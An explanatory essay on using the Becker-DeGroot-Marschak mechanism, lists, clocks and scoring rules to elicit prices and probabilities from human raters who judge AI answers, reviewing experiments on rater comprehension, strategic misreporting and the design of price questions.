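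A price for an improvement is easier to interpret when buyers can judge quality for themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, sold people the chance to play one simple computer game instead of another. Some participants used an AI coding agent to redesign a basic game, such as falling blocks, and an AI produced other redesigns without human help. In the first study, buyers tried the basic game and a redesigned one, then stated the most they would pay to play the redesigned one for at least a minute. A spinner set a price between $0 and $1, and those who bought paid it out of their bonuses.

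Buyers were willing to pay 37 cents on average for a game designed by a person and 47 cents for one designed by the AI alone. Professional designers didn't close the gap. Over the whole experiment, telling buyers who had designed each game made no detectable difference to the AI's advantage, which was 6.8 cents when they didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. These prices are good evidence about quality, because a game that people enjoy playing is to that extent a good game, and players can tell for themselves whether they enjoy it.

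### The price of the work

A requester could also use the selling version of BDM, with a random wage as the offer, to find the lowest wage a rater would accept to judge a batch of answers. This would help the requester set fair pay or learn which tasks raters dislike most.

A rater's reservation price gives no information about the answers, and using it to hire may attract the wrong raters. Suppose two raters both value their time at $15 an hour. One takes six minutes to check a tax answer, so she needs $1.50. The other plans to spend 30 seconds and mark it "sound", so he needs only 12.5 cents. If the requester draws a wage of 50 cents, only the careless rater takes the job. Both stated their true reservation price, but for different work, and the requester can't tell them apart without checking what they do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists selection by a platform's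 contracting process among the factors that determine what feedback a developer gets.

Conlon and Schwardmann also put a price on work, but theirs was the most participants would pay to do it. Participants stated this price before designing a game, knowing that skipping the task meant giving up its bonus. About 92% were willing to pay something, and the average was 41 cents. This price combines the bonus they expected with how much they thought they would enjoy designing, minus the effort. Most of them did enjoy it, but a rater who checks tax answers all day may not.

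Each of these questions had only a 1% chance of counting. By the formula in the last section, overstating the price by 20 cents costs a participant 2 cents on average when the question counts, or 0.02 cents overall. Participants therefore had very little reason to work out an exact figure.

### A claim that pays if the answer is correct

The requester can ask about correctness more directly by selling a ticket that pays $1 if the answer turns out to be correct. If raters value the ticket at its average payout, one who sees a flaw might bid 40 cents and one who sees no flaw might bid 90 cents. The bid no longer depends on whether the rater needs tax advice or likes the writing style.

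*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment. Each of the 577 participants first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. They paid from a fixed endowment, and the trades were real.

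| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid as a share of the $0.50 reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

The success rate participants saw fell from 90% to 50%, but their bids fell by only 12 percentage points as a share of the reward. If the bids reflected only participants' beliefs about the tool, those who saw one failure would have expected it to succeed barely more than half the time.

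The bids probably reflected more than participants' beliefs about the tool. Participants had to write its instructions themselves, so their bids also depended on their confidence in their own prompts and the effort of writing them. Some may also have disliked the risk of paying and getting nothing. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference ($0.23 against $0.25). Difficulty did affect answers to a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be, so beliefs may have changed without changing the bids.

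The price of a claim on correctness has the same weakness as the other prices, because a rater fooled by a persuasive wrong answer will truthfully bid 90 cents for a claim that turns out to be worthless. Its advantage is that the rater loses money by being wrong and so has a reason to look harder, provided that somebody eventually settles the claim. Anthis and colleagues could settle claims because they knew what each diagram was supposed to look like, but a requester who wants tax answers judged may have nobody who knows which are correct.

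### Prices that nobody pays

Whitfill and Slocum's raters never bought anything. The authors write that ideally they would have collected the money, but that this is difficult with language models. They rely on a finding from experimental economics that real and hypothetical prices usually don't differ much. Some judgements weren't in money, because the authors also tried having raters value each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. They kept both kinds of judgement in the dataset.

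Hypothetical prices may be less of a problem for training than for market research. If every rater doubled all their prices because no real money was involved, dividing by each rater's standard deviation would remove the error. This would not correct for raters who exaggerate more on some topics than on others. For example, they might name a large sum for a medical correction because that seems responsible.

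The raters earned about $15 an hour plus bonuses for accuracy, rather than being paid through BDM. Whitfill and Slocum measured accuracy by how well the raters' judgements matched one another. A bonus like this rewards a rater for guessing what the others will say, whether or not the rater agrees with it.

Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, explained the full BDM procedure to participants but didn't carry out the trades either. The 117 participants rated writing by four unnamed language models on three tasks: explaining opportunity cost, drafting an email to a manager and helping to plan a trip. Each participant then chose a model and bid for it from a $15 allowance, against a random price between $0 and $15. Karim acknowledges that payments didn't depend on the bids, and describes the bids as hypothetical or weakly incentivised.

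The average bid was $6.70, and about one participant in eight bid nothing. Karim found no significant link between how beautiful people thought the writing was and how much they bid. Each extra point on a seven-point scale went with a bid 52 cents higher (standard error 65 cents). Karim concludes that users expect good style and won't pay extra for it.

The data don't really support this conclusion. A standard error of that size is compatible with anything from a discount of about 75 cents per point to a premium of about $1.80. The ratings for clarity, tone and conciseness didn't predict bids either, and all the ratings together explained less than 1% of the variation. It seems more likely that the bids were too noisy to show much about any quality of the writing. It also isn't clear what participants were bidding on. Karim describes it in one place as premium access to the preferred model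 and in another as use of the chosen text, which participants could reasonably have valued very differently.

*PRISM-X* also used hypothetical bids but did find differences between models. Each participant bid on all four models, so the researchers could compare bids from the same person. Karim collected only one bid per person, and people differ widely in how much they would pay for any AI subscription. A requester who wants to compare outputs should therefore have the same raters price all of them.

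A single search of preprints posted since 2024 found no study that carried out BDM trades to produce training labels, though it may have missed some. Whitfill and Slocum come closest, having trained a model on prices that nobody paid. Conlon and Schwardmann carried out trades, as did Anthis and colleagues, but neither team trained a model on the bids. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes another BDM sale, also run to study consumers, of a label that reveals which AI systems have poor data security.

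One reason for the gap may be that text is hard to sell to someone who has just judged it. A rater has to read both responses to say how much better one is, and after that they usually have no need to buy either. In the home office example, the rater could write down the figures. The experiments with real trades avoided this problem by selling something people hadn't used yet, either another minute of play or a new attempt at a diagram. A requester could do the same by selling future access to whichever model wrote the better answer, but then the price would measure the model's expected usefulness, not the quality of the answer being judged.

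### Raters who want to steer the model

If a requester used BDM prices as training labels, a rater's price would affect what the model learns as well as what the rater buys. This would break the condition that a report has no consequence outside the trade. For example, a tax adviser who would rather people didn't rely on AI might put low prices on good answers.

The last section showed that the best bid is then v + kR, where v is the true value, k is what each extra dollar on the bid is worth to the rater outside the trade, and R is the highest possible price. If the requester carries out only a fraction q of the trades, the average cost of a wrong bid falls to q(b − v)² / (2R), and the best bid becomes

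v + kR / q

One label among thousands has little influence on a model, so k may be tiny. Suppose it is a tenth of a cent and prices run up to $10. If every trade happens, the rater overbids by 1 cent, and if only one in 50 happens, by 50 cents. If no trade happens, as with Whitfill and Slocum's prices, nothing in the payment discourages exaggeration.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether an outside stake changes the prices people name. Producers earned what buyers said they were willing to pay, so a buyer could help a human designer by naming a higher price. In one study, they told some buyers that the designer would receive this money and told others that their price wouldn't affect the designer's earnings. The price gap between AI-designed and human-designed games was about the same in both groups. This suggests that people don't inflate prices much to help a stranger, although the estimates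 weren't very precise. A rater with strong political views might also care more about what a model learns.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who misreport their preferences to influence a trained model. In their setting, several raters with different preferences compare responses, and the developer tries to serve them as well as possible on average. They prove that a single strategic rater can make the outcome of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else gets their way by pretending to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody.

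Preventing this completely requires a strategyproof method, meaning one in which honesty is a dominant strategy for every rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the benefit that the best model would provide. The proof uses a result about voting, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed voter decide or always choose between the same two options, and both can turn out very badly for the group.

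With extra assumptions about which models are possible, Kleine Buening and colleagues get a much better result from a method based on medians. Suppose five raters price the same improvement at $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. Whitfill and Slocum's squared-error objective would fit the average, which is $3. If the last rater says $10 instead of $5, the average rises to $4, but the median stays at $3. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to estimates of each rater's preferences. This makes honesty approximately optimal for raters, and the results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

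Dividing prices by each rater's standard deviation gives less protection, because it corrects for a rater who multiplies every price by ten but not for one who exaggerates only on the topic they care about.

A more drastic solution is to ignore how strong people's preferences are. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can get a strategyproof method by reducing each person's preferences to a vote for one of two options on each question the model will face. Nobody can then gain by overstating how much they care. But the votes no longer show how much each correction matters, which is what Whitfill and Slocum wanted prices to measure. A vote to correct dangerous medical advice counts no more than a vote to correct a spelling mistake.

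Payments can in theory preserve both the sizes and the honesty. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which generalises Vickrey's auction and charges each person for the harm their report does to everyone else. If one person's report makes the model worse for the others by a total of $3, that person pays $3. The paper shows that people usually gain by misreporting when the developer maximises total benefit without payments, and that payments of this kind make honesty a dominant strategy.

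That scheme is for clients who want a model fine-tuned to their preferences and can be charged for it. Raters work to earn money, and most would presumably not accept a job that might charge them for their opinions. The requester would also have to calculate how much each rater's report changed the model's value to the other raters, which relies on the valuations that the raters themselves supply. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, so they avoid them altogether.

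## Running the price question so that raters understand it

Under BDM the honest price is the best one, but that only helps if raters understand the procedure. Economists test whether people understand it by asking them to price something with a known cash value. If someone prices a card worth exactly $2 at any other amount, they have most likely misunderstood the procedure.

### Pricing a card worth $2

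Cason and Plott (2012) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (final version 2014). They gave each of 245 students a card redeemable for $2. Each student wrote down the price at which they would sell the card, then turned it over and peeled off some tape to see a randomly drawn price. This was the selling version of BDM, so students who didn't sell redeemed the card for $2. The highest price that could be drawn varied from $4 to $8.

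The best price to ask was $2, but only 16.7% of students asked for a price within 5 cents of that. When they repeated the task after seeing the first round's results, 31.1% did. Most of the wrong prices were too high, and they rose with the top of the price range, which should have made no difference.

Students had little chance to learn from these mistakes. Someone who asks $3 loses money only if the drawn price is between $2 and $3. With prices up to $6, that happens one time in six. By the loss formula for BDM, the average loss is 1² / (2 × 6), or about 8 cents.

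Later experiments with similar instructions produced no better results. In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (Späth, 2023), 150 people at a Potsdam laboratory priced an object worth either 60 or 30 euro cents. The prices were drawn from 0 to 100 cents, and the instructions were short and had no examples. Only 13% priced the object correctly when it was worth 60 cents, and 5% when it was worth 30.

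On average, people asked 73 cents for the more valuable object and 54 cents for the other. Späth concludes that BDM is suitable for comparing goods even when the exact figures are wrong. That seems right for ranking them, but a 30-cent difference in value became a 19-cent difference in price. A correct ranking isn't enough for a developer who trains a model on the sizes of price differences, as Whitfill and Slocum did.

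### Why people ask for the wrong price

Cason and Plott think that many students mistook the procedure for a first-price auction, in which a seller receives the price they asked for. Under that rule, a seller who asks $2 for a $2 card gains nothing. If prices run up to R, a seller who asks b sells with probability (R − b)/R and gains b − 2 from a sale, so the best price is halfway between $2 and R. That is $4 when prices run to $6, and $5 when they run to $8. This mistake accounts for the two main patterns in the data, that students asked high prices and that they asked more when the top of the range was higher. Some students also said they should be paid the price they had asked for.

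Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, found broadly the same errors but don't accept that this misunderstanding is enough to explain them. If people misprice the card only because they think they are in a first-price auction, they should do well in a real one. The pattern of misunderstanding that fitted the BDM prices couldn't explain what people did in closely related tasks. Participants treated BDM and a first-price auction as the same task even when they saw the two together and were warned that they were different. This looks to me more like general confusion than a clear but mistaken idea of the rules.

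Drichoutis and Nayga (2019), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, found no sign of the first-price mistake. They had 269 Greek students sell a €5 card under either BDM or a first-price version while remembering either one letter or six. Remembering six letters made BDM prices worse, and the students' choices began to look random, but it had little effect on prices in the first-price version. Students who scored well on a reasoning test largely coped with the extra load. A requester should probably ask for prices while the tax answer is still on the screen, so that raters don't have to remember it while working out what to bid.

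Random answers would also rise with the top of the range, since a number picked at random from a wider range is higher on average. This pattern alone therefore makes it hard to tell the explanations apart. *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026) reports average prices for a $3 card under three ranges, which help a little.

| Top of the range | Average price people asked | Best price in a first-price auction | Average of random prices |
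|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $2.68 | $3.50 | $2 |
| $6 | $3.41 | $4.50 | $3 |
| $12 | $5.45 | $7.50 | $6 |

The first-price mistake alone can't explain the first row, where people asked less than the card was worth, and random answers alone can't explain the second, where the average was above both $3 figures. But if a quarter of people were honest, a quarter made the first-price mistake and half answered at random, the averages would be about $2.63, $3.38 and $5.63, close to the real ones. Three averages can't establish this, and the same mixture fits Späth's results badly, because it predicts an average of 60 cents for the 60-cent object instead of the actual 73. Different groups of people may well make different mistakes.

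Attitudes to risk are another possible cause, since a wider range makes the payoff more variable and people might adjust their prices in response. Drichoutis, Horlick and Palma (2025) tested this in *Payoff variance in preference elicitation with the BDM mechanism* and report that risk preferences didn't correlate with how far people's prices shifted.

Misunderstanding also doesn't explain every odd pattern in people's prices. Sellers usually ask more for a good than buyers offer for it, and Cason and Plott warn that mistakes about BDM can produce patterns like this. An experiment at the University of Zurich tested whether the gap disappears among people who understand BDM. The 139 students first bought or sold a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs, then a box of chocolates. They also had to work out what they would end up with at every possible price.

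Of these students, 81 priced the card correctly and got all the calculations right on the first try. Among them, sellers still asked an average of about 7.65 francs for the chocolates, while buyers offered 4.63. A requester who compares prices from two groups of raters should have both groups buy or both groups sell, even if everyone has passed a test.

### Whether higher stakes help

If people make mistakes because they lose little money by them, a higher chance of being paid according to their decisions should reduce those mistakes. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024) tested this in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation* with 2,575 people online. Each person priced a $1 card and a $3 card, with prices running up to $4, $5 or $6. Some were certain to be paid according to their decisions, others had a 50%, 1% or 0.2% chance, and for a fifth group the money was hypothetical.

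The average error was 50% to 55% of the card's value in every group. It made no difference whether one round counted or all six. Over the whole experiment, only 15.5% of prices were exactly right. Raising the top of the price range from $4 to $6, however, increased the average price of the $1 card by 42 cents.

This is some evidence that people err because they are confused, not because they don't care enough to try. But even the people who were certain to be paid had little at stake. Asking $1.50 for the $1 card, with prices up to $4, costs about 3 cents on average when the round counts. The experiment compared small incentives with smaller ones, so it doesn't show what a $5 penalty would do.

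It also doesn't show that hypothetical prices are fine for ordinary goods, because people with a card don't need to think about what the thing is worth to them. Drichoutis and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ahles and co-authors in which people named higher prices when no money was involved, while a 1% chance of a real trade worked about as well as a guaranteed one. A requester could therefore carry out only one trade in a hundred, as long as raters have no outside reason to exaggerate.

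### A single price, a list or separate screens

The shortest version of the question asks the rater for a single price. It is quick, but raters must work out for themselves how that price affects what they get. If their prices cluster in the middle of the range or barely change between items, they may not have understood the question.

With a list, the rater chooses between the item and each of several amounts of money. Healy recommends this format, partly because Holt and Smith found in 2016 that people stated probabilities more accurately with a list than when the instructions described a random draw. He also points out that the rater doesn't start with anything and only picks between two options, which presumably avoids the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. In a sale of snack bars, people found a list easier to understand than BDM but gave about the same prices.

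The Zurich students also used a list, and 70% of them switched at the right place for the card, compared with 16.7% of Cason and Plott's students. The list recorded prices to the nearest franc, but allowing Cason and Plott's students an error of 50 cents raises their share only to 23%. The Zurich screen also showed the payoff from every choice, and the students had to calculate those payoffs again before confirming, so the list may not explain the whole difference.

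Presenting choices as a list seems to affect people's answers, whatever the payment rule. According to Healy's note, Brown and Healy (2018), *Separated decisions*, got truthful answers only when the rows appeared on separate screens in random order. Drichoutis and colleagues mention work by Freeman and Mayraz in which people took more risks when a choice was part of a list, even if they knew in advance which choice would count.

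Separate screens also let raters contradict themselves, for example by refusing to buy access to an AI tool at $2.50 and then agreeing at $3.50. Brown and Healy found more of these reversals on separate screens and argue that they reflect people's real preferences, since the format gave raters no reason to misreport. If so, software that forces raters to switch only once conceals their indecision but doesn't resolve it. I would worry less about a reversal between neighbouring prices than about a rater who accepts $8.50 and refuses $1.50, which suggests that they aren't reading the questions.

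Showing raters ten separate screens for every tax answer would be far too slow for everyday work. Healy would stay with the list in most cases, and notes that the list answers in his experiment with Brown were still right on average. A requester can check whether this holds for their own raters by showing the separate screens to a small random sample of them. If the sample's average prices differ from those of raters who see the list, the list is distorting prices.

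### A moving price

Another option is a rising-price clock. Suppose a rater values a month's access to the tool at $3. The computer draws a secret price between $0 and $10, and then a displayed price rises from zero. The rater can stop the clock at any time. If the display reaches the secret price before the rater stops it, the rater buys at that price. Otherwise, there is no sale.

The rules about who buys and at what price are the same as in BDM, but raters can more easily see what to do. At $2.50, a rater who values the access at $3 loses nothing by waiting, because any sale before $3 is a gain and they can still stop at $3. At $3.50, waiting can only lead to a bad purchase. The comparison is harder with a sealed bid, because an honest bid of $3 might win nothing while an inflated bid of $5 might buy the access for 50 cents. According to Drichoutis and Nayga, Li (2017) calls this kind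 of mechanism obviously strategy-proof and found that people are honest more often in a rising-clock auction than in a sealed second-price one.

The advantage doesn't seem to carry over to BDM. In *Is There a Better Way to Elicit Valuations than the BDM?*, Brown, Liu and Tsoi had people sell items of known value in a laboratory. They tried a falling clock, the version for sellers, and a BDM with extra help in understanding the payoffs. Neither gave more accurate prices than ordinary BDM. A list that offered falling prices one at a time seemed to reduce misunderstandings about the rules but didn't make prices more accurate overall.

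A clock also gives the requester less information. If the secret price is $1.50 and the rater buys, the requester learns only that the access is worth at least $1.50 to the rater. The requester could let the clock run until the rater stops it and reveal the secret price afterwards, but then the rater can no longer rely on the simple reasoning above. I wouldn't use a clock for routine rating, because there is little evidence in its favour. Anyone who does should look for raters who stop it immediately or never stop it.

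Raters could also compete in an auction. Drichoutis and colleagues had groups of four people compete to sell their cards, with the lowest offer winning and the second-lowest setting the price. In the auction, 43% of offers came within 10% of the card's value, compared with 31% under BDM. People asked 16 cents too little on average in the auction, compared with 29 cents too much under BDM. These comparisons are rough because the two experiments used different card values.

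### Comprehension questions and practice

Telling raters that honest answers earn them the most isn't enough. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* notes that experimenters often tell participants this, and reports that the top of the price range can still influence the prices sellers ask.

Comprehension questions aren't a reliable fix either. Drichoutis and colleagues used worked examples, comprehension questions with corrections, minimum reading times and attention checks, and still got exact prices only 15.5% of the time. People can answer a question about the rules correctly but fail to apply them, or they can guess the answer. Because of guessing, Horlick and colleagues planned to record wrong attempts in their survey, which has 11 comprehension questions that people must answer correctly to continue. A rater who needs six tries at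 "What do you receive if the price is $4?" has probably not understood the answer.

Burchardi, De Quidt and colleagues, however, found in *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field* that 86% of participants in rural Uganda bid the right amount for a voucher of known value. They tested several versions of BDM, and results differed little between them. It isn't obvious why the Ugandan participants did so much better than American students, but their result rules out the idea that BDM is too hard for most people.

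Short reading time may explain some of the mistakes. In Späth's experiment, each extra minute spent on the instructions was associated with about a 12-point higher chance of a correct price. Careful people may both read longer and make fewer mistakes, so this doesn't prove that slowing raters down would help. The result is still a reason to pay raters for the time they spend on the instructions, especially when their other work has a time limit.

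Practice with items of known value is probably the most useful check. Späth suggests it for testing instructions in advance and as a control question during a study. The requester should use at least two cards with different values printed on them and add a few questions about payoffs, because a rater can price a single card correctly by copying its number without understanding how the sale works. A rater who prices both cards near the middle of the range is guessing, and one who prices both too high may think they will receive the price they ask for.

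Excluding everyone who fails the checks can skew the sample. In Zurich, the students who passed every check scored higher on a reasoning test than those who didn't. This may not matter if the requester wants to know whether tax answers are correct, but if they want to know what ordinary users prefer, they would be leaving out a particular kind of user. It is better to explain the mistake and offer another practice round first, then check whether excluding the raters who still fail changes the results.

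Späth also mentions Dizon-Ross and Jayachandran's proposal to have people price a benchmark good alongside the good of interest. If a rater's price for a familiar item is unusually high, their other prices may be too high for the same reason.

### Choosing the price range

The price range has to include every value that a rater might reasonably hold, or the requester can't tell a value at the limit from one beyond it. Among ranges that meet this requirement, a narrower one is better because it makes mistakes cost raters more and leaves less room for their answers to drift upwards. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* warns that earlier studies may have got biased selling prices by using upper limits well above anything a real buyer would consider.

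These considerations favour setting the top of the price range only a little above the highest plausible value and using the same range for all raters. To test whether the range affects the answers, the requester can randomly give some raters a different top and have everyone price the same card. If the range has no effect, the two groups' average prices should be equal.

Keeping the range fixed may not remove the problem, because prices for items near its ends could still be distorted. Horlick and colleagues planned to have people price cards worth $3, $6 and $9 on a range from $0 to $12. They predicted that people would ask too much for the $3 card and too little for the $9 card, because answers drift towards the middle of the range. If that is right, a requester who uses one range for both good and bad answers will underestimate the difference between them.

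### A question for the tax example

A ticket that pays $1 if a tax answer is sound has a natural range, since it can't be worth less than nothing or more than $1. Suppose a tax specialist will check the answer next week. The question could read:

> You have just read an answer about deducting a home office. We will give you either a ticket or some money. The ticket pays $1 if our tax specialist finds the answer sound, and nothing otherwise. The money could be any of ten amounts: 5 cents, 15 cents, 25 cents and so on, up to 95 cents. For each amount, decide whether you would rather have the money or the ticket. We will then pick one of the ten amounts at random and give you whichever you chose for that amount. Your choices have no effect on which amount we pick or on whether we offer you more work. To save time, just tell us the smallest amount you would take instead of the ticket. If we pick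 that amount or a larger one, you will get the money. Otherwise, you will get the ticket.

A rater who saw a flaw and values the ticket at 40 cents should answer 45 cents, and one who saw no flaw and values it at 90 cents should answer 95 cents. If the first rater answers 75 cents instead, they also get the ticket when the random amount is 45, 55 or 65 cents, and lose 4.5 cents on average.

Before the real question, the requester can replace the ticket with a card that pays 60 cents for certain, and then with one that pays 20 cents. The right answers are 65 cents and 25 cents. After each answer, the screen should show the rater what they would receive for two or three of the amounts and let them change their answer.

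If raters drifted towards the middle as much as Späth's participants did, the 50-cent gap between a ticket on an answer that looks sound and one on an answer that looks flawed would shrink to about 31 cents. The requester can also use the practice cards, whose values are 40 cents apart, to detect this drift. If the raters' average answers for the cards are only 25 cents apart, the requester should expect a similar shrinkage with the tickets.

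## Paying for a stated probability that an answer is correct

The ticket in the last section paid $1 if a tax specialist found the answer sound, and the rater said how much money they would take instead. That amount depends on both the rater's attitude to risk and how likely they think the answer is to be sound. A rater who gives the answer a 0.40 chance of being sound but prefers a sure payment might settle for 30 cents, and a requester who read that price as a probability would get 0.30.

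Another version of BDM removes this problem by offering chances of winning the same prize instead of cash. Healy traces it to a 1981 paper by Grether and a 2009 formal analysis by Karni, though he thinks the idea originated in Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*.

### How the question works

Suppose the prize is $20, and somebody will establish next week whether the tax answer is sound.

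1. The rater states the chance that the answer is sound.
2. A random device picks a percentage, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely.
3. If this percentage is at or below the stated chance, the rater gets a bet on the answer, which pays $20 if the answer is sound and nothing otherwise.
4. If the percentage is higher, the rater gets a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning $20.

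The requester can also present this as a list. Each row offers the rater either the bet on the answer or a lottery ticket, and the ticket's chance of winning rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. A rater who saw a flaw should take the bet up to the 40% row and the ticket in later rows. A rater who saw no flaw should take the bet up to the 90% row.

### Why the rater's own probability is the best report

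The proof works as it did for prices. The rater's own probability is p, the one they state is q, and the one the device picks is r. A wrong report matters only if r falls between p and q. If q is too high, the rater then holds a bet that they think wins with probability p, when an honest report would have got them a ticket that wins with the higher probability r. If q is too low, they get a ticket that wins with probability r and miss a bet that they think is more likely to win. Stating p is therefore a dominant strategy.

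The rater's attitude to risk doesn't matter because the bet and the ticket have the same two outcomes, $20 or nothing. A cautious person and a keen gambler both prefer a 50% chance of $20 to a 40% chance. The argument also holds without expected utility theory, as long as the rater treats each possible draw separately, which is the monotonicity assumption again.

The overall chance of winning is

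qp + (1 − q²) / 2

The first part is the chance of getting the bet, q, times the chance that it wins. The second is the chance of getting a ticket, 1 − q, times the average ticket's chance of winning, (1 + q)/2. A rater with p = 0.40 has a 0.16 + 0.42 = 58% chance of winning with an honest report and a 0.24 + 0.32 = 56% chance after stating 0.60. With a $20 prize, stating 0.60 therefore lowers the rater's expected payment by 40 cents.

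In general, a wrong report costs (q − p)²/2 times the prize, so small errors are as cheap here as they were with prices.

These prizes are expensive. An honest rater wins 58% of the time after seeing a flaw and 90.5% of the time after seeing none, so in the tax example the average payment is $16.80 per answer. The requester could cut the average to about 17 cents by paying out on one randomly chosen answer in 100, but stating 0.60 would then cost the rater only 0.4 cents on average.

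### What the proof assumes about raters

*Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the result. Raters must prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one, which is easy to accept. They must also treat a bet on the answer exactly like a lottery with the same probability of winning, and they must have no other financial stake in whether the answer is sound.

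Some people dislike bets with unknown odds. Such a rater might think the answer has a 40% chance of being sound, but accept a ticket with a known 35% chance of winning in place of a bet on the answer, and so state 35%. They would probably also understate the chance that the answer is flawed. The requester can check for this by asking for both probabilities and paying for one chosen at random. If the two add up to 90%, dislike of unknown odds is a likely reason.

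A rater who has already used the answer in their own tax return has an outside stake in whether it is correct. If it is flawed, they will owe money, so $20 may be worth more to them in that case, but the bet on the answer would pay nothing. This gives them a reason to understate the chance that the answer is correct and hope for a ticket instead. The simplest remedy is to have somebody else rate that answer.

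Requesters often want a verdict as well as a probability. If they pay a bonus for a correct verdict, a badly designed confidence question could change which verdict the rater gives. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) explains why a BDM question about the rater's chosen verdict avoids this. With an honest report, the chance of winning the prize is (1 + p²)/2, where p is now the chance that the verdict is right. This rises with p and depends on nothing else about the verdict, so the verdict more likely to earn the bonus also gives the rater a better chance of winning the prize. For example, a rater who saw a flaw wins the prize 68% of the time by answering "flawed" with 60% confidence, and 58% of the time by answering "sound" with 40% confidence.

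### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that sets the payment from the stated probability and the outcome, with no random draw. The best known is the quadratic rule, which Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. With a $20 maximum, it pays

$20 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the answer is sound, and $20 × (1 − q²) if it is flawed.

The expected payment is highest where its slope with respect to q is zero, which means p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, and so q = p. But stating p is best only for raters who care just about the average payment. A rater who states 50% gets $15 whether or not the answer is correct, so a rater who dislikes risk has a reason to move towards 50%.

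Hossain and Okui's 2013 binarized rule uses the same formula to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. The rater's attitude to risk no longer matters, for the same reason as in BDM. The table shows the chances of winning for a rater who saw a flaw.

| Stated chance | BDM: if sound | BDM: if flawed | BDM: overall | Binarized: if sound | Binarized: if flawed | Binarized: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
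| 40% | 82% | 42% | 58% | 64% | 84% | 76% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 57.5% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 92% | 32% | 56% | 84% | 64% | 72% |

Under the binarized rule, stating 60% lowers the chance of winning the prize by four percentage points, an expected loss of 80 cents and twice the loss under BDM. Healy shows in *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture slides updated in March 2026, that the loss is always twice as large, because the BDM formula contains exactly half the quadratic penalty. He also shows that no other rule that pays in chances of a prize does better than the binarized rule at maintaining the incentive against small errors across the whole range of beliefs.

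BDM's advantage is that the rater has less to work out. To see that 40% is best under the binarized rule, a rater has to average the 64% and the 84%, weighted by their own belief. In a BDM list, they only need to pick the option they prefer in each row. Healy proves that the binarized rule is incentive-compatible at every scale of payment only for people who do this averaging, while the list also works for people who don't.

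### Lists and clocks

*Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu* (Holt and Smith, 2016) compared a quadratic scoring rule, a BDM question answered with a number, and a two-stage list. A computer drew coloured marbles from one of two cups with different mixes, and people stated the "chances out of 100" that the marbles came from a particular cup. The correct answer followed from Bayes' rule, like the 0.40 and 0.90 in the tax example. People who used the two-stage list gave the correct probability more often and made smaller errors on average.

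The two stages keep the list short. In Sun's description, the person fills in a coarse table, then a finer one covering the range where they switched. A rater could first choose between the bet and tickets of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, then fill in only the ten rows around the switch. Each answer still requires two tables, so the method suits a small sample of difficult answers better than a whole day's work.

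Karni also described a version with a rising clock, like the one for prices but showing a percentage. If the rater stops the clock before it reaches the secret number, they get a lottery ticket with that number as its chance of winning. Otherwise, they get the bet on the answer. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, found that when enough participants were naive, the clock measured beliefs more accurately than asking them to state a number, partly because more people followed the dominant strategy.

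The other reason they give is that, as with prices, the clock hides the report of any rater who hasn't stopped it in time, which removes some naive reports but also some good ones. A rater who thinks an answer is 90% likely to be correct reveals an exact number only 10% of the time, and one who thinks it is 40% likely does so 60% of the time. Any given rater would put 80% of tax answers, the ones that look sound, at 90% and the rest at 40%, so the requester would get an exact number for only 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 20% of tax answers.

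Asking for the chance that the answer is flawed would raise this to 80%, because most of the beliefs would then be near the bottom of the scale. A requester who wants to use a clock should consider this when choosing the wording. The earlier experiments with prices also found that a clock did not improve accuracy, so the case for using one depends on how many raters are likely to misunderstand a plain question.

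### Whether explaining the payment makes reports more honest

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people who knew the binarized rule's incentives reported less honestly than people who didn't, the opposite of what should happen if the incentives make people honest. They told Pittsburgh students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn, such as 3 in 10, and asked them to report that chance. Everyone knew that an honest report gave them the best chance of winning $8.

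| What participants learned about the payment | Reports that differed from the true chance |
|---|---|
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% |
| A description in words as well | 24.5% |
| The exact chances of winning, plus a calculator | 32.5% |
| The exact chances of winning | 41.5% |

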